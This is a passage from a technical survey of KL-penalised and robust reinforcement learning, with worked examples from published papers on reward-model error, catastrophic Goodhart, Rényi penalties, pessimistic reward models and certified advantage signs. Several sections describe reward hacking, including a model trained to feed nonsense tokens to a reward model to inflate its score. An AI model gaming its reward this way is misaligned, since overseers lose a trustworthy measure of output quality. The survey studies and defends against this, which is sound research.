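Let two actions have rewards 1 and 0, with a uniform reference policy and $\tau=1$. The best policy makes each action's probability proportional to $\pi_0(a)e^{r(a)/\tau}$, which gives $(0.73, 0.27)$. Its expected reward is 0.73 and its penalty is 0.11, so its guaranteed value is 0.62.

The adversary does the most harm by subtracting $(0.38,-0.62)$, which lowers the first reward and raises the second. Both actions then have a reward of 0.62, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. Brekelmans and colleagues call this indifference, a familiar property of equilibria in game theory. They credit the one-step result to Ortega and Lee.

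A policy that always takes the first action would also earn 0.62 against that particular change. But the adversary would instead raise the second reward enormously, which doesn't help the agent because it never takes that action, and lower the first by almost 0.69. The policy therefore guarantees only 0.31, half as much as the previous policy, even though it has the highest expected reward under the original rewards.

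Changing $\tau$ changes both the set and the best policy:

| $\tau$ | Best policy | Worst subtraction | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.99995, 0.00005) | (0.07, −0.93) | 0.93 |
| 1 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.38, −0.62) | 0.62 |
| 10 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.49, −0.51) | 0.51 |

A larger $\tau$ covers more wrong rewards but guarantees less reward. As $\tau$ grows, the policy approaches the reference and the guarantee approaches the reference's average reward, which is 0.5 here.

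A robust policy can be deterministic. Brekelmans and colleagues also study the α-divergences, a family of penalties that includes KL. In one of their examples, two actions have rewards 1.1 and 0.8, and the penalty has $\alpha=2$ and strength 0.1. The best policy always takes the first action. The adversary subtracts $(0.05,-0.15)$ from the rewards, which leaves the actions worth 1.05 and 0.95. Indifference therefore fails, and the policy's guaranteed value is 1.05.

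### Errors that fall outside the set

A reward model could fail in a simple and plausible way by overrating one bad answer and scoring everything else correctly. This failure is outside the set because the true reward is lower than the model's score for that answer and isn't higher for any other.

The equivalence still gives a bound in this case, because one can subtract a constant from $\Delta r$ until it meets the limit. For any error at all,

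$$\text{expected true reward}\;\ge\;J(\pi)-\tau\ln\sum_a\pi_0(a)e^{\Delta r(a)/\tau}.$$

When $\tau=1$ and the reference model gives an answer once in a thousand times, overrating that answer by 5 lowers the guarantee by 0.14, and overrating it by 10 lowers it by 3.1. Because of the exponential, large errors can greatly lower the guarantee even when they're rare. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that their probability falls too slowly as their size grows, the sum can be infinite and the bound useless.

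### Tasks with several steps

When actions lead to new situations, called states, the adversary can alter the reward in every state, within the same limit each time. The penalised objective then bounds the total reward over time, usually discounted so that each step of delay multiplies a reward by a fraction $\gamma$. For the best policy under a KL penalty, the worst amount the adversary can subtract from an action's reward is the action's advantage, which is how far its value exceeds the penalised value of the state. This amount is negative for actions worse than the state's value, so the adversary raises their reward.

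Brekelmans and colleagues show this in a small grid world where the agent gets 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. In the square next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards the pill and raises the reward for moving towards the water. They check that the altered values are equal across actions in every square, which confirms that the trained policies are optimal. With a weak penalty, the policy is almost deterministic and the adversary can do little.

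### Is the training reward in the set?

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that maximum-entropy training protects against a range of altered rewards, but they also write that it is "not robust with respect to the reward function it is trained on". That sentence comes from a passage about changed environments, where the training reward deliberately differs from the target reward. However, their plots of the reward set also suggest this lack of robustness, and Brekelmans and colleagues dispute these plots.

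Eysenbach and Levine use the limit $\sum_a e^{\Delta r(a)/\tau}\le1$, without the reference probabilities. If the adversary changes nothing, the left-hand side equals the number of actions, so the original reward is outside the set. With a finite list of actions, the set contains only rewards that are higher than the original for every action, so the guarantee isn't much use.

In the two-action example, the entropy objective is 1.31 at the best policy. This exceeds the original reward for either action, so it can't be a guarantee for that reward, under which the policy's expected reward is 0.73. The worst case in this set adds 0.31 to the first action's reward and 1.31 to the second's. The KL objective for the same policy is lower by $\ln2$, or 0.69, which gives 0.62 again. Every reward in the set is also lowered by 0.69, and the set now includes the original reward.

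The missing constant also explains why Eysenbach and Levine found that more entropy regularisation shrinks the set, while Brekelmans and colleagues found that it enlarges it. The constant is $\tau\ln n$, so omitting it pushes the set further from the original reward as $\tau$ grows. With the reference probabilities included, the subtraction $(0.38,-0.62)$ gives a sum of 22 at $\tau=0.1$, 1 at $\tau=1$, and 0.99 at $\tau=10$. An adversary can therefore make this subtraction only if the penalty is strong enough.

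Brekelmans and colleagues have the stronger argument, although the two sides disagree about how to describe the policy, not about what the policy is. Eysenbach and Levine rightly point out that a larger set isn't always better, for either policies or classifiers.

### When the environment changes instead

Even when the reward is right, actions may have different consequences from those in training. For example, a robot arm might meet an obstacle or a heavier object. Eysenbach and Levine handle this by turning a change in the environment into a change in the reward.

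Let $p$ be the training environment's transition probabilities, $\tilde p$ the adversary's, and $R$ the total reward over $T$ steps. The average of $R$ under $\tilde p$ equals its average under $p$ after multiplying by $\tilde p/p$ at each step. Because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm (Jensen's inequality),

$$\ln\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}[R]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\ln R+\sum_t(\ln\tilde p_t-\ln p_t)\Big].$$

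The change in the environment now appears as a term $\ln p_t-\ln\tilde p_t$ subtracted at each step, and an entropy bonus already protects against this kind of adversary.

The price is that the reward appears inside a logarithm. A second use of Jensen's inequality splits $\ln R$ into separate steps, and the agent must train on the pessimistic reward

$$\bar r=\frac1T\ln r+\text{entropy of the next state}.$$

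The logarithm gives low rewards more weight and requires all rewards to be positive. The entropy term favours situations where the outcome is already random, which are harder for an adversary to exploit. If the environment is equally random everywhere, this term is constant and the agent can ignore it. Otherwise someone has to know or estimate that randomness, which Eysenbach and Levine count as a limitation.

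The result is only a lower bound because each use of Jensen's inequality replaces a quantity with a smaller one. For example, with rewards of 1 and 100 over two steps and no randomness, the total is 101, but the logarithms reduce it to 20 before the adversary acts.

The printed bound, $T\exp(\bar J)$, where $\bar J$ is the maximum-entropy objective with the pessimistic reward, also needs a correction. In a one-step task with one action, a reward of 1 and ten equally likely next states, the return is always 1, but the formula gives a lower bound of 10. The proof replaces the limit $\varepsilon$ on the adversary with a penalty, then omits $\varepsilon$ from the final value. The bound $T\exp(\bar J-\varepsilon)$ does hold. Since $\varepsilon$ is fixed, maximising $\bar J$ still maximises a lower bound, so the paper's main conclusion holds, but the guaranteed return is smaller.

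The set of environments is unusual too. In an example where the next state has Gaussian noise, Eysenbach and Levine observe that the adversary must increase the variance, because any change that leaves it the same has an infinite penalty. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a steady push in one direction with unchanged noise, which is perhaps the first disturbance an engineer would think of. Eysenbach and Levine also leave open whether maximum-entropy training is robust over more standard sets, such as those limited by KL divergence.

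### The experiments

The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In one, a simulated robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search algorithm looked for the most harmful displacement of the hole. For small displacements, the standard and maximum-entropy policies both succeeded nearly 100% of the time. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy policy solved the task, and at larger displacements neither did.

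The reason seems to be that the maximum-entropy policy used many routes to the hole, while the standard policy always took the same one. The result was similar when Eysenbach and Levine trained a robot to push a puck to a goal and then added a barrier of three 3 cm blocks. The standard policy almost always hit the barrier, but the maximum-entropy policy often went around it. When they instead displaced the puck after 20 steps, only the policy with the largest entropy bonus coped with the larger displacements.

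Adding random noise to a standard policy didn't have the same effect. In a navigation task, the noise got some agents around a new obstacle but also sent agents into areas with a large penalty. The maximum-entropy policy was nearly deterministic close to those areas and more random later on.

These agents appear to have trained on ordinary task rewards instead of the pessimistic ones. For example, the navigation task subtracts 10 for entering a forbidden area, and the theorem doesn't apply to negative rewards. The results are good evidence that varied behaviour helps, but they don't test the bound.

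Eysenbach and Levine evaluated agents on four simulated control tasks using the worst reward the adversary could choose, $r-\ln\pi$. Only agents given maximum-entropy training did well. This is unsurprising because the average of this reward is the expected reward plus the entropy, which is what maximum-entropy training maximises.

A smaller experiment is more informative. It used ten problems, each with five actions and five possible reward functions. The goal was to find the policy with the best worst-case reward across all five functions. The proposed method looks for a training reward whose uncertainty set contains all five, then applies maximum-entropy training to it. On a scale where 1 is the best possible, this method averaged 0.91, while choosing at random scored 0.60. A crude form of pessimism, which optimises the lowest of the five rewards for each action, scored 0.56, slightly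 worse than choosing at random.

### Starting from the uncertainty set

In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) work in the opposite direction, choosing the uncertainty set first and deriving the penalty from it. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of a task with several steps, with states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities.

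Suppose the adversary may change the rewards in each state by a vector of length at most $\alpha_r$. The worst change lies along the policy's vector of action probabilities $\pi_s$, and the penalty is $\alpha_r\|\pi_s\|$. This penalty is again a dual norm, with probabilities in place of weights.

This set can reverse which policy is more robust in the two-action example. With $\alpha_r=0.5$, always taking the first action guarantees 0.5, because the adversary can lower its reward by at most 0.5. The policy $(0.73,0.27)$ guarantees only 0.34. The adversary here can lower both rewards with no offsetting increase, so putting some probability on the worse action gives poor protection. Randomness therefore helps against the KL adversary but hurts against this one, and a user who doesn't know which errors to expect can't tell which policy is safer.

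Derman and colleagues also recover the KL penalty, but from a smaller set of rewards than Brekelmans and colleagues use. They let each action's reward fall by at most $\tau\ln(\pi(a)/\pi_0(a))$, so their set depends on the policy. For the policy $(0.73,0.27)$, the first action's reward can fall by at most 0.38 and the second's must rise by at least 0.62. The set used by Brekelmans and colleagues also allows the first to fall by 0.6 if the second rises by 1.73. This larger set covers more rewards with the same worst case.

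Uncertain transitions require a second penalty. Let $v$ be the value function, which lists the total reward to expect from each state. If the adversary changes the transition probabilities, it changes the average value of the next state. With a change of size at most $\alpha_P$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a total penalty of

$$\|\pi_s\|\,\big(\alpha_r+\gamma\,\alpha_P\|v\|\big).$$

The new term contains the value function because ending up in the wrong state matters more when more reward is at stake. Such problems are called twice regularised because they have one penalty on the policy and another on the value function.

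The match is exact only if the adversary may use transition tables that aren't valid probabilities. Suppose there are two possible next states, each worth 100. Changing their probabilities can't lower the expected value as long as they still add up to 1. But $\|v\|$ is 141, so with $\alpha_P=0.01$, $\gamma=0.9$ and a deterministic policy the penalty is 1.27. The adversary causes this loss by lowering both probabilities, so that they add up to less than 1. For real environments, the penalised value is therefore a lower bound that may be too pessimistic.

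The method also limits $\alpha_P$, which must be below $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt{|S|})$ for repeated updates of the value function to converge, where $|S|$ is the number of states. With $\gamma=0.99$, that limit is about 0.002 for 25 states and 0.00001 for a million. A second condition ensures that higher future values never lower the current one. Derman and colleagues say its interpretation is unclear, but it requires $\alpha_P$ to be at most the smallest transition probability from the state. If some next state is impossible, as most are in an ordinary grid world, the condition holds only for $\alpha_P=0$.

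In practice, the penalties make robust planning much faster. On a 5×5 grid, evaluating one policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalties and 54.8 seconds with a robust method that solves for the worst case at every step. Both methods gave the same values. Finding the best policy took 0.03 seconds with the penalties and 118.6 seconds with the robust method. Ordinary planning without robustness took 0.01 seconds.

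### A neural policy that is only roughly optimal

The planning results assume a table with a separate entry for every state and an algorithm that finds the best policy. A neural network shares its weights across states, and its training may stop well short of the best policy. Indifference then no longer holds, and another policy may have a better guarantee.

The KL guarantee still holds, because the equivalence holds for every policy. For a single decision, the guaranteed value of a policy $\pi$ is lower than that of the best policy, $\pi_*$, by exactly $\tau D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_*)$. For the policy that always takes the first action, this shortfall is $\ln(1/0.73)=0.31$, the difference between the guaranteed values of 0.62 and 0.31. Brekelmans and colleagues give a general form of the shortfall for other penalties.

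One can also estimate the guaranteed value of a trained network by sampling its actions and averaging $r-\tau\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$. This is far easier than bounding the Lipschitz constant of a deep classifier. It doesn't require a penalty during training, so it also applies to on-policy training (training on the model's own outputs) without a KL penalty, if the model happens to stay close to the reference. However, like the average KL divergence, this average can look good even when a few prompts are bad.

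The estimate applies only to the policy that generated the samples. Users often run a trained policy by always taking its most probable action. In the two-action example, this turns $(0.73,0.27)$ into $(1,0)$ and halves the guarantee, even though the network's weights don't change.

Sampling also cannot show whether the reward's errors lie within the set, because that depends on the true reward for every answer the reference model might give, including rare ones no one has checked.

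## KL penalties in language model training: when reward errors are too large

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) normally starts from a language model that has already had supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on good answers. This model also serves as the reference $\pi_0$. People compare pairs of its responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the responses people prefer. In the standard Bradley–Terry formula, people prefer the first response with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores mean an even split, and a gap of 0.69 means a two-to-one preference for the higher-scoring response. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to increase its average score, usually minus a KL penalty.

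The learned reward is wrong in places because the comparisons are limited and people are inconsistent. Sahu and Wells (2026) add in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* that a single score can't represent people who want different things. Training makes the problem worse by moving the policy towards responses unlike those that people compared. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* using Dr.GRPO, which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those scoring above the group's average. As the KL divergence grew, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50%, which is chance level.

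Most experiments of this kind use a stronger reward model, which is not used in training, as a stand-in for human judgement. Its score is called the gold reward. The training reward usually keeps rising while the gold reward peaks and then falls, which researchers call reward hacking.

### How large an error the penalty covers

Let $h(a)$ be the amount by which the reward model overrates response $a$. The true reward is then $r-h$, and the previous section's bound for arbitrary errors rearranges to a limit on the average of $h$ under the trained policy:

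$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[h]\;\le\;\tau\Big(D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{h/\tau}\big]\Big).$$

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) uses the same bound for the absolute error.

Suppose $\tau=0.05$ and the reference model gives a bad kind of response once in a million. The adversary's limit for that kind of response is $0.05\ln(10^6)$, or about 0.69 reward units. Suppose also that all responses are equally good and the reward model overrates only the bad kind. The table shows the policy that maximises the penalised reward for errors around this limit.

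| Error | Share of bad responses after training | Amount to subtract from the guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.001 |
| 0.69 | 50% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 99.8% | 0.31 |
| 3 | almost 100% | 2.31 |

Below the limit, the penalty protects against reward errors. A little above it, the model shifts entirely to the bad response, and each further unit of error lowers the guaranteed reward by one unit. An error of 0.69 isn't extreme, since it only turns an even comparison into a two-to-one preference.

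The largest reward error that the penalty can offset depends on the total probability of all responses with the same flaw. A single page of text may be so improbable under the reference model that the penalty can offset an error of 60 units on it. But if the reward model scores flattery too highly, and 1% of the reference model's responses are flattering, the penalty can offset an error of at most 0.23 units.

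How rare large errors must be depends on $\tau$. If the chance of an error above $x$ falls like $e^{-x/s}$, the average of $e^{h/\tau}$ is finite only when $\tau$ is larger than $s$. The bound holds for every positive $\tau$, so we can use a larger value in it than in training. For normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the best choice of $\tau$ gives $\mathbb{E}_\pi[h]\le s\sqrt{2D}$. At a divergence of 8, the average error is at most $4s$, and some policy reaches this maximum. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential, the average of $e^{h/\tau}$ is infinite for every positive $\tau$ and the bound gives no guarantee.

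### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that things can go wrong when the upper bound is infinite, which the infinite bound alone doesn't prove. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any target $M$ and any $\varepsilon>0$, some policy has an average reward above $M$ and a KL divergence below $\varepsilon$. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it.

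The construction picks a high threshold $t$ and raises the total probability of rewards above $t$ to $c/t$, keeping their relative probabilities the same. Each of these rewards is at least $t$, so the average rises by about $c$ or more. If $\bar F(t)$ is the original probability of exceeding $t$, the KL divergence is at most roughly

$$\frac ct\ln\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}.$$

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost tends to zero. For the exponential tail $e^{-t}$, the logarithm equals $t$ and the cost stays near $c$. Here are the divergences for $c=10$:

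| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding it | KL, tail $e^{-t}$ | KL, tail $t^{-3}$ | Order-2 Rényi divergence, tail $t^{-3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.7 | 1.06 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 10.0 | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

The last column is for one of the proposed repairs. With the tail $t^{-3}$, the average reward rises by about 15 in every row, while the KL penalty almost disappears. The policy nearly always behaves like the reference model, but very rarely it produces an output with an enormous score.

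A language model can carry out this construction because its reward depends only on the finished text. Any distribution over texts corresponds to a policy that chooses each token (a word or part of a word) with the right conditional probability. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true quality of responses is light-tailed, a policy's average quality approaches the reference model's as the KL divergence between them approaches zero. The measured reward can therefore grow without limit while average quality barely changes.

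Training won't necessarily find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty weight, the reward and the divergence will more likely both grow, so quality can grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a target value. If a model can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme the exploits are, then once the reward is large it will lower quality, because that frees some of the KL budget with less loss of reward than exploiting less often.

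Bounded rewards prevent catastrophic Goodhart. The bound must apply to the reward of each response, because applying a bounded function only to the average reward still allows near-optimal policies with almost no gain in quality. Clipping can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose clipped reward gives it no incentive to avoid huge losses. A bound also doesn't prevent ordinary reward hacking, since an error of 1 was enough for the bad response to get most of the probability when $\tau=0.05$.

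### Light tails also require independence

Kwa and colleagues prove a matching positive theorem. The learned reward is $V+X$, where $V$ is the true quality and $X$ is the error. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, the average quality of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weight goes to zero.

The role of independence is easy to see from the form of the best policy, which multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{(V+X)/\tau}=e^{V/\tau}e^{X/\tau}$. If $V$ and $X$ are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of $V$. The policy's quality is then exactly what it would have been with a perfect reward model and the same penalty. (This requires the average of $e^{X/\tau}$ to stay finite as $\tau$ shrinks, which rules out errors with a tail like $e^{-x}$.)

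Real reward errors probably aren't independent of quality. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes its largest errors on rambling ones. Kwa and colleagues show that assumptions weaker than independence can fail. In their example, quality is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when quality lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so the reward model is correct on average at every level of quality. As we select for higher scores, nearly all the selected responses come from the middle band, because a large error is far more likely than exceptional quality. Their average quality tends to 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but within the band better responses reach a high score more easily.) If the error were normal with standard deviation 2 at every level of quality, the average would grow without limit.

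Dependence may also explain why researchers see reward hacking with reward models whose scores look light-tailed. If so, checking the tails isn't enough to show that a KL penalty is safe.

### What the tails look like

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, and so did Starling's scores on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

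They also searched adversarially for text with a high Starling score. The best result was so improbable under Llama that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama. That policy would gain only 0.026 in reward. A policy exploiting a heavy tail should need a much smaller KL divergence for the same gain.

This is decent evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models, but weaker evidence about the exponential average in the bound. A sample of 16,000 texts will usually miss a flaw that appears once in a million responses, and the first table shows how much such a flaw can matter. The measurements are also of rewards rather than errors, and a light-tailed reward suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

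Newer measurements are less reassuring about attacks. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to exploit an 8-billion-parameter reward model by feeding it token sequences directly, including nonsense. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became clearly heavier than normal. The gold reward rose at first and then declined while the target reward kept rising. The result shows that a reward model can contain extreme errors that ordinary sampling wouldn't reveal. It doesn't establish the theorems' premise, because they concern the tail under the reference model and this tail developed under a policy trained to attack.

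### Penalties on large probability ratios

In the construction above, a few responses become vastly more likely than they were, and the KL divergence hardly registers this because it averages the logarithm of the ratio $\pi/\pi_0$. A Rényi divergence averages a power of the ratio instead:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_a\pi_0(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\right)^{\alpha},\qquad\alpha>1.$$

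As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the divergence of order $\alpha$ becomes the KL divergence. The last column of the table on catastrophic Goodhart shows that the order-2 penalty for the exploit rises as the KL penalty approaches zero.

For order 2, the Cauchy–Schwarz argument used earlier for reweighted training examples gives a bound directly:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[h]\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[h]+\text{sd}_{\pi_0}(h)\sqrt{e^{D_2}-1}.$$

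The uncertainty set contains every error with a given mean and standard deviation under the reference model, including errors whose tail decays as $t^{-3}$. The bound loosens quickly as the divergence grows, with the multiplier rising from 0.32 at a divergence of 0.1 to 148 at a divergence of 10.

Zhang and colleagues prove a slower-growing bound on the rise in reward, using the Rényi divergence $D_\alpha$ of any order $\alpha$ above 1. If the probability of a reward more than $x$ away from its mean falls at least as fast as $e^{-(x/C)^\theta}$, up to a constant, the bound grows like $D_\alpha^{1/\theta}$. With $\theta=\tfrac12$, for example, the tail is heavy enough for a KL penalty to fail, but the bound grows only with the square of the Rényi divergence. The theorem doesn't cover power-law tails such as $t^{-3}$. Where it applies, it rules out unlimited inflation of the reward, but it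 doesn't show that a small move is harmless, because the bound stays above $2C$ even when the policy hasn't moved.

The form of the best policy also changes. With a KL penalty, a response's probability grows exponentially with its reward. With an order-2 penalty, it grows linearly above a threshold and is zero below it, so a response whose reward is far too high gains much less probability.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and made the reward heavy-tailed by raising its magnitude to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which preserves the ranking of responses. Under the KL penalty the gold reward rose and then collapsed, while under Rényi divergence penalties of order 2 to 10 it generally rose and levelled off. They kept the penalty weight at 1 throughout. A Rényi divergence of order above 1 is at least as large as the KL divergence, so the higher orders also meant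 a heavier penalty, and a larger KL weight might have prevented some of the collapse.

Best-of-$n$ sampling limits probability ratios without any penalty. The system samples $n$ responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest score. This makes each response at most $n$ times as likely as it was under the reference model, so the average error is at most $n$ times the reference model's average absolute error. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for the tails they consider, the reward grows at most like $(\ln n)^{1/\theta}$.

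In 2024, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed penalising shifts in the states a policy visits instead of shifts in its actions. This makes sense for a robot or a game-playing agent, since a slightly different action can lead to a completely different state. With a language model, though, the state is the text so far and the final state is the whole response, so a KL penalty on final states is the same as a KL penalty on responses. Kwa and colleagues note that the weakness they found also affects KL penalties on visited states.

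### Pessimism about the reward

Instead of restraining the policy, one can make the reward model itself cautious. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called PET, in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. Take the policy that samples $n$ responses and picks the one that reward model $r$ scores highest. PET looks for the $r$ that minimises

$$\big(\text{score of that policy under }r\big)-\big(\text{score of the reference policy under }r\big)+\beta\times\big(\text{loss on the human comparisons}\big).$$

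In effect, the adversary chooses among the reward models that fit the comparisons about equally well. If the comparisons contain little information about some kind of response, the adversary can choose a reward model that gives those responses lower reward and still fits the comparisons about as well.

The accompanying theorem compares best-of-$n$ sampling under the PET reward with best-of-$n$ sampling under any other reward model in the class. With $N$ comparisons, the shortfall in true reward shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. The theorem assumes that the true reward is in the class, that rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, and that the data cover the policy in the comparison. The bound also contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$, which is about 22,000 for $R=5$, so the bound is informative only with an enormous dataset.

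The experiments used the TL;DR dataset, where the task is to summarise online posts, and a language model judged each summary against one written by a person. The policies, with 1 billion parameters, trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

| Reward model | KL penalty in training | Wins against human summaries | Final KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
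| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Pessimism prevented the collapse without a KL penalty, but it beat an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty by only 0.6 points. The theorem also covers best-of-$n$ sampling, not PPO. PET did better at writing positive film reviews, scoring 98.3% against 91.8% for ordinary PPO with a KL penalty.

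Pessimism can go too far, because a policy that assumes the worst about every good response has little reason to prefer any of them. Wang and colleagues therefore minimise the worst-case regret, the gap between the policy's reward and the best reward possible under the same altered scores. They define the uncertainty set as a Wasserstein ball around the learned reward. Only average rewards matter here, so the ball reduces to a simple limit: for each prompt, the changes to the scores of all responses may add up to at most $\delta$ in absolute value. The worst regret is then

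$$\delta+\max_i(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i,$$

where $\hat r_i$ is the learned score of response $i$. The adversary spends its entire budget on raising one response that scores well but that the policy rarely gives.

For three responses with scores 1, 0.8 and 0 and $\delta=0.5$, the regret-robust policy is $(0.7, 0.3, 0)$. A policy that maximises the worst-case reward under the same limit is $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, which gives the first two responses equal probability even though the first scored higher. Wang and colleagues prove that the regret-robust policy achieves at least as much true reward whenever the learned scores rank every response correctly. This is a strong assumption, because reward hacking begins when the ranking is wrong.

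The experiments applied the method to a model with 0.5 billion parameters, without a KL penalty, and averaged the results over five runs. With this method, the gold reward peaked at 1.43 above its starting value, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for training on the worst-case reward. Reaching these peaks in practice requires knowing when to stop training. The training algorithm also departs from the exact formula, because it uses only a few sampled responses and rescales their probabilities within each group. The experiments support the approach, but the proved bound on regret doesn't apply to the trained model.

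### Which training signals to trust

In Dr.GRPO, a response's advantage is its score minus the average score of its group. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, so an error in the sign trains the model in the wrong direction. Ono and colleagues ask how large the reward model's error must be to flip the sign.

They let the adversary change only the reward model's last layer, which computes a linear score $w\cdot f+b$ from a list of features $f$. If $w$ moves by at most $\varepsilon$, the advantage $A_j$ of response $j$ changes by at most $\varepsilon\|f_j-\bar f\|$, where $\bar f$ is the group's average feature list. The sign is therefore safe up to the radius

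$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\|f_j-\bar f\|}.$$

This is the formula for the robustness of a linear classifier, except that the adversary shifts the weights instead of the input. The method, SignCert-PO, replaces each advantage with its worst case, $(1-\varepsilon/\Delta_j)A_j$. If a response has an advantage of 0.4 and its features lie 2 units from the average, its radius $\Delta_j$ is 0.2. Its influence on training halves at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and reverses direction at $\varepsilon=0.3$.

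The certificate is exact, but it covers only errors in the last layer. Ono and colleagues found that it also predicts fairly well which signs survive changes to the whole reward model, with a rank correlation of 0.72. They set $\varepsilon$ so that a chosen fraction of each batch falls below it, which means the radius isn't based on any estimate of how wrong the reward model is.

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of six settings. The gain was largest for the smallest model, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia on TL;DR, which beat human summaries 60.0% of the time with SignCert-PO and 21.0% with Dr.GRPO. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the win rates were 91.2% and 89.9%. On the same task with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, SignCert-PO scored 66.0% and BSPO, which discourages responses unlike the training data, scored 78.3%. SignCert-PO also doesn't replace the KL penalty. At a penalty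 weight of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

### Preferences that differ from the training data

Even a reward model that fits its data well can fail if the language model's users have different preferences from the people who supplied the comparisons. Sahu and Wells address this with DRO-REBEL, which puts the uncertainty set around the training data. It builds on the REBEL algorithm, which samples two responses to a prompt and adjusts the policy to minimise the squared difference between the change in their relative log-probability and the difference in their rewards. In DRO-REBEL, the adversary may replace the training distribution of prompts, response pairs and reward differences with any other in a Wasserstein, KL or $\chi^2$ ball around it.

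The main theorems show that, for a policy with $d$ parameters trained on $n$ samples, the squared distance between the learned parameters and the ideal robust ones shrinks like $d/n$ for the Wasserstein and KL balls, ignoring logarithms. Earlier analyses of robust preference training gave $\sqrt{d/n}$. With 100 parameters and 10,000 samples, the new rate gives 0.01 and the earlier one 0.1, up to constants. For the $\chi^2$ ball, Sahu and Wells prove the $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate and conjecture $d/n$.

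These results assume rewards that are linear in known features, policies of a similarly simple form, and data that vary in every relevant direction. They also assume that errors in the observed reward differences average to zero for each pair of responses, so the analysis doesn't cover a reward model that consistently overrates flattery. The theorems show that training gets close to the robust solution for a chosen ball, but they don't show how large the ball should be.

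In practice the Wasserstein version adds the approximate gradient penalty described earlier for small shifts. The KL version gives more weight to examples with a high loss.

In one experiment, Sahu and Wells trained GPT-2 models on a reward that weighted anger at 0.1 and fear at 0.9, then changed the mixture at test time. The reward of the non-robust methods fell steadily as the mixture moved away from the training mixture, while the $\chi^2$ version was the most stable. In another experiment, the robust versions did better on three qualities not used in training, including honesty and coherence. These results are encouraging for moderate changes in preferences, but a policy that exploits the reward model's errors is a different problem.

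### Training without the KL term

Some recent large-scale training omits the KL term. Setting $\tau=0$ shrinks the uncertainty set described in the previous section to just the learned reward, so the objective no longer protects against any reward error. This matters less if a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, because there is less error to protect against.

The bound on the average error still applies to such a model at its measured divergence. In the PET experiments, if the reward errors were normal with standard deviation $s$, the average error could be at most $4.3s$ for the ordinary policy trained with a penalty and $19.6s$ for the one trained without. The second policy was much worse. But the pessimistic policy trained without a penalty was the best of the four, even though its limit was $15.1s$. A large divergence therefore removes the guarantee without showing that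 the model is bad, and only evidence about the reward model's errors on the new responses can show whether it is.

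## Small changes to the weights: flat minima and safety after fine-tuning

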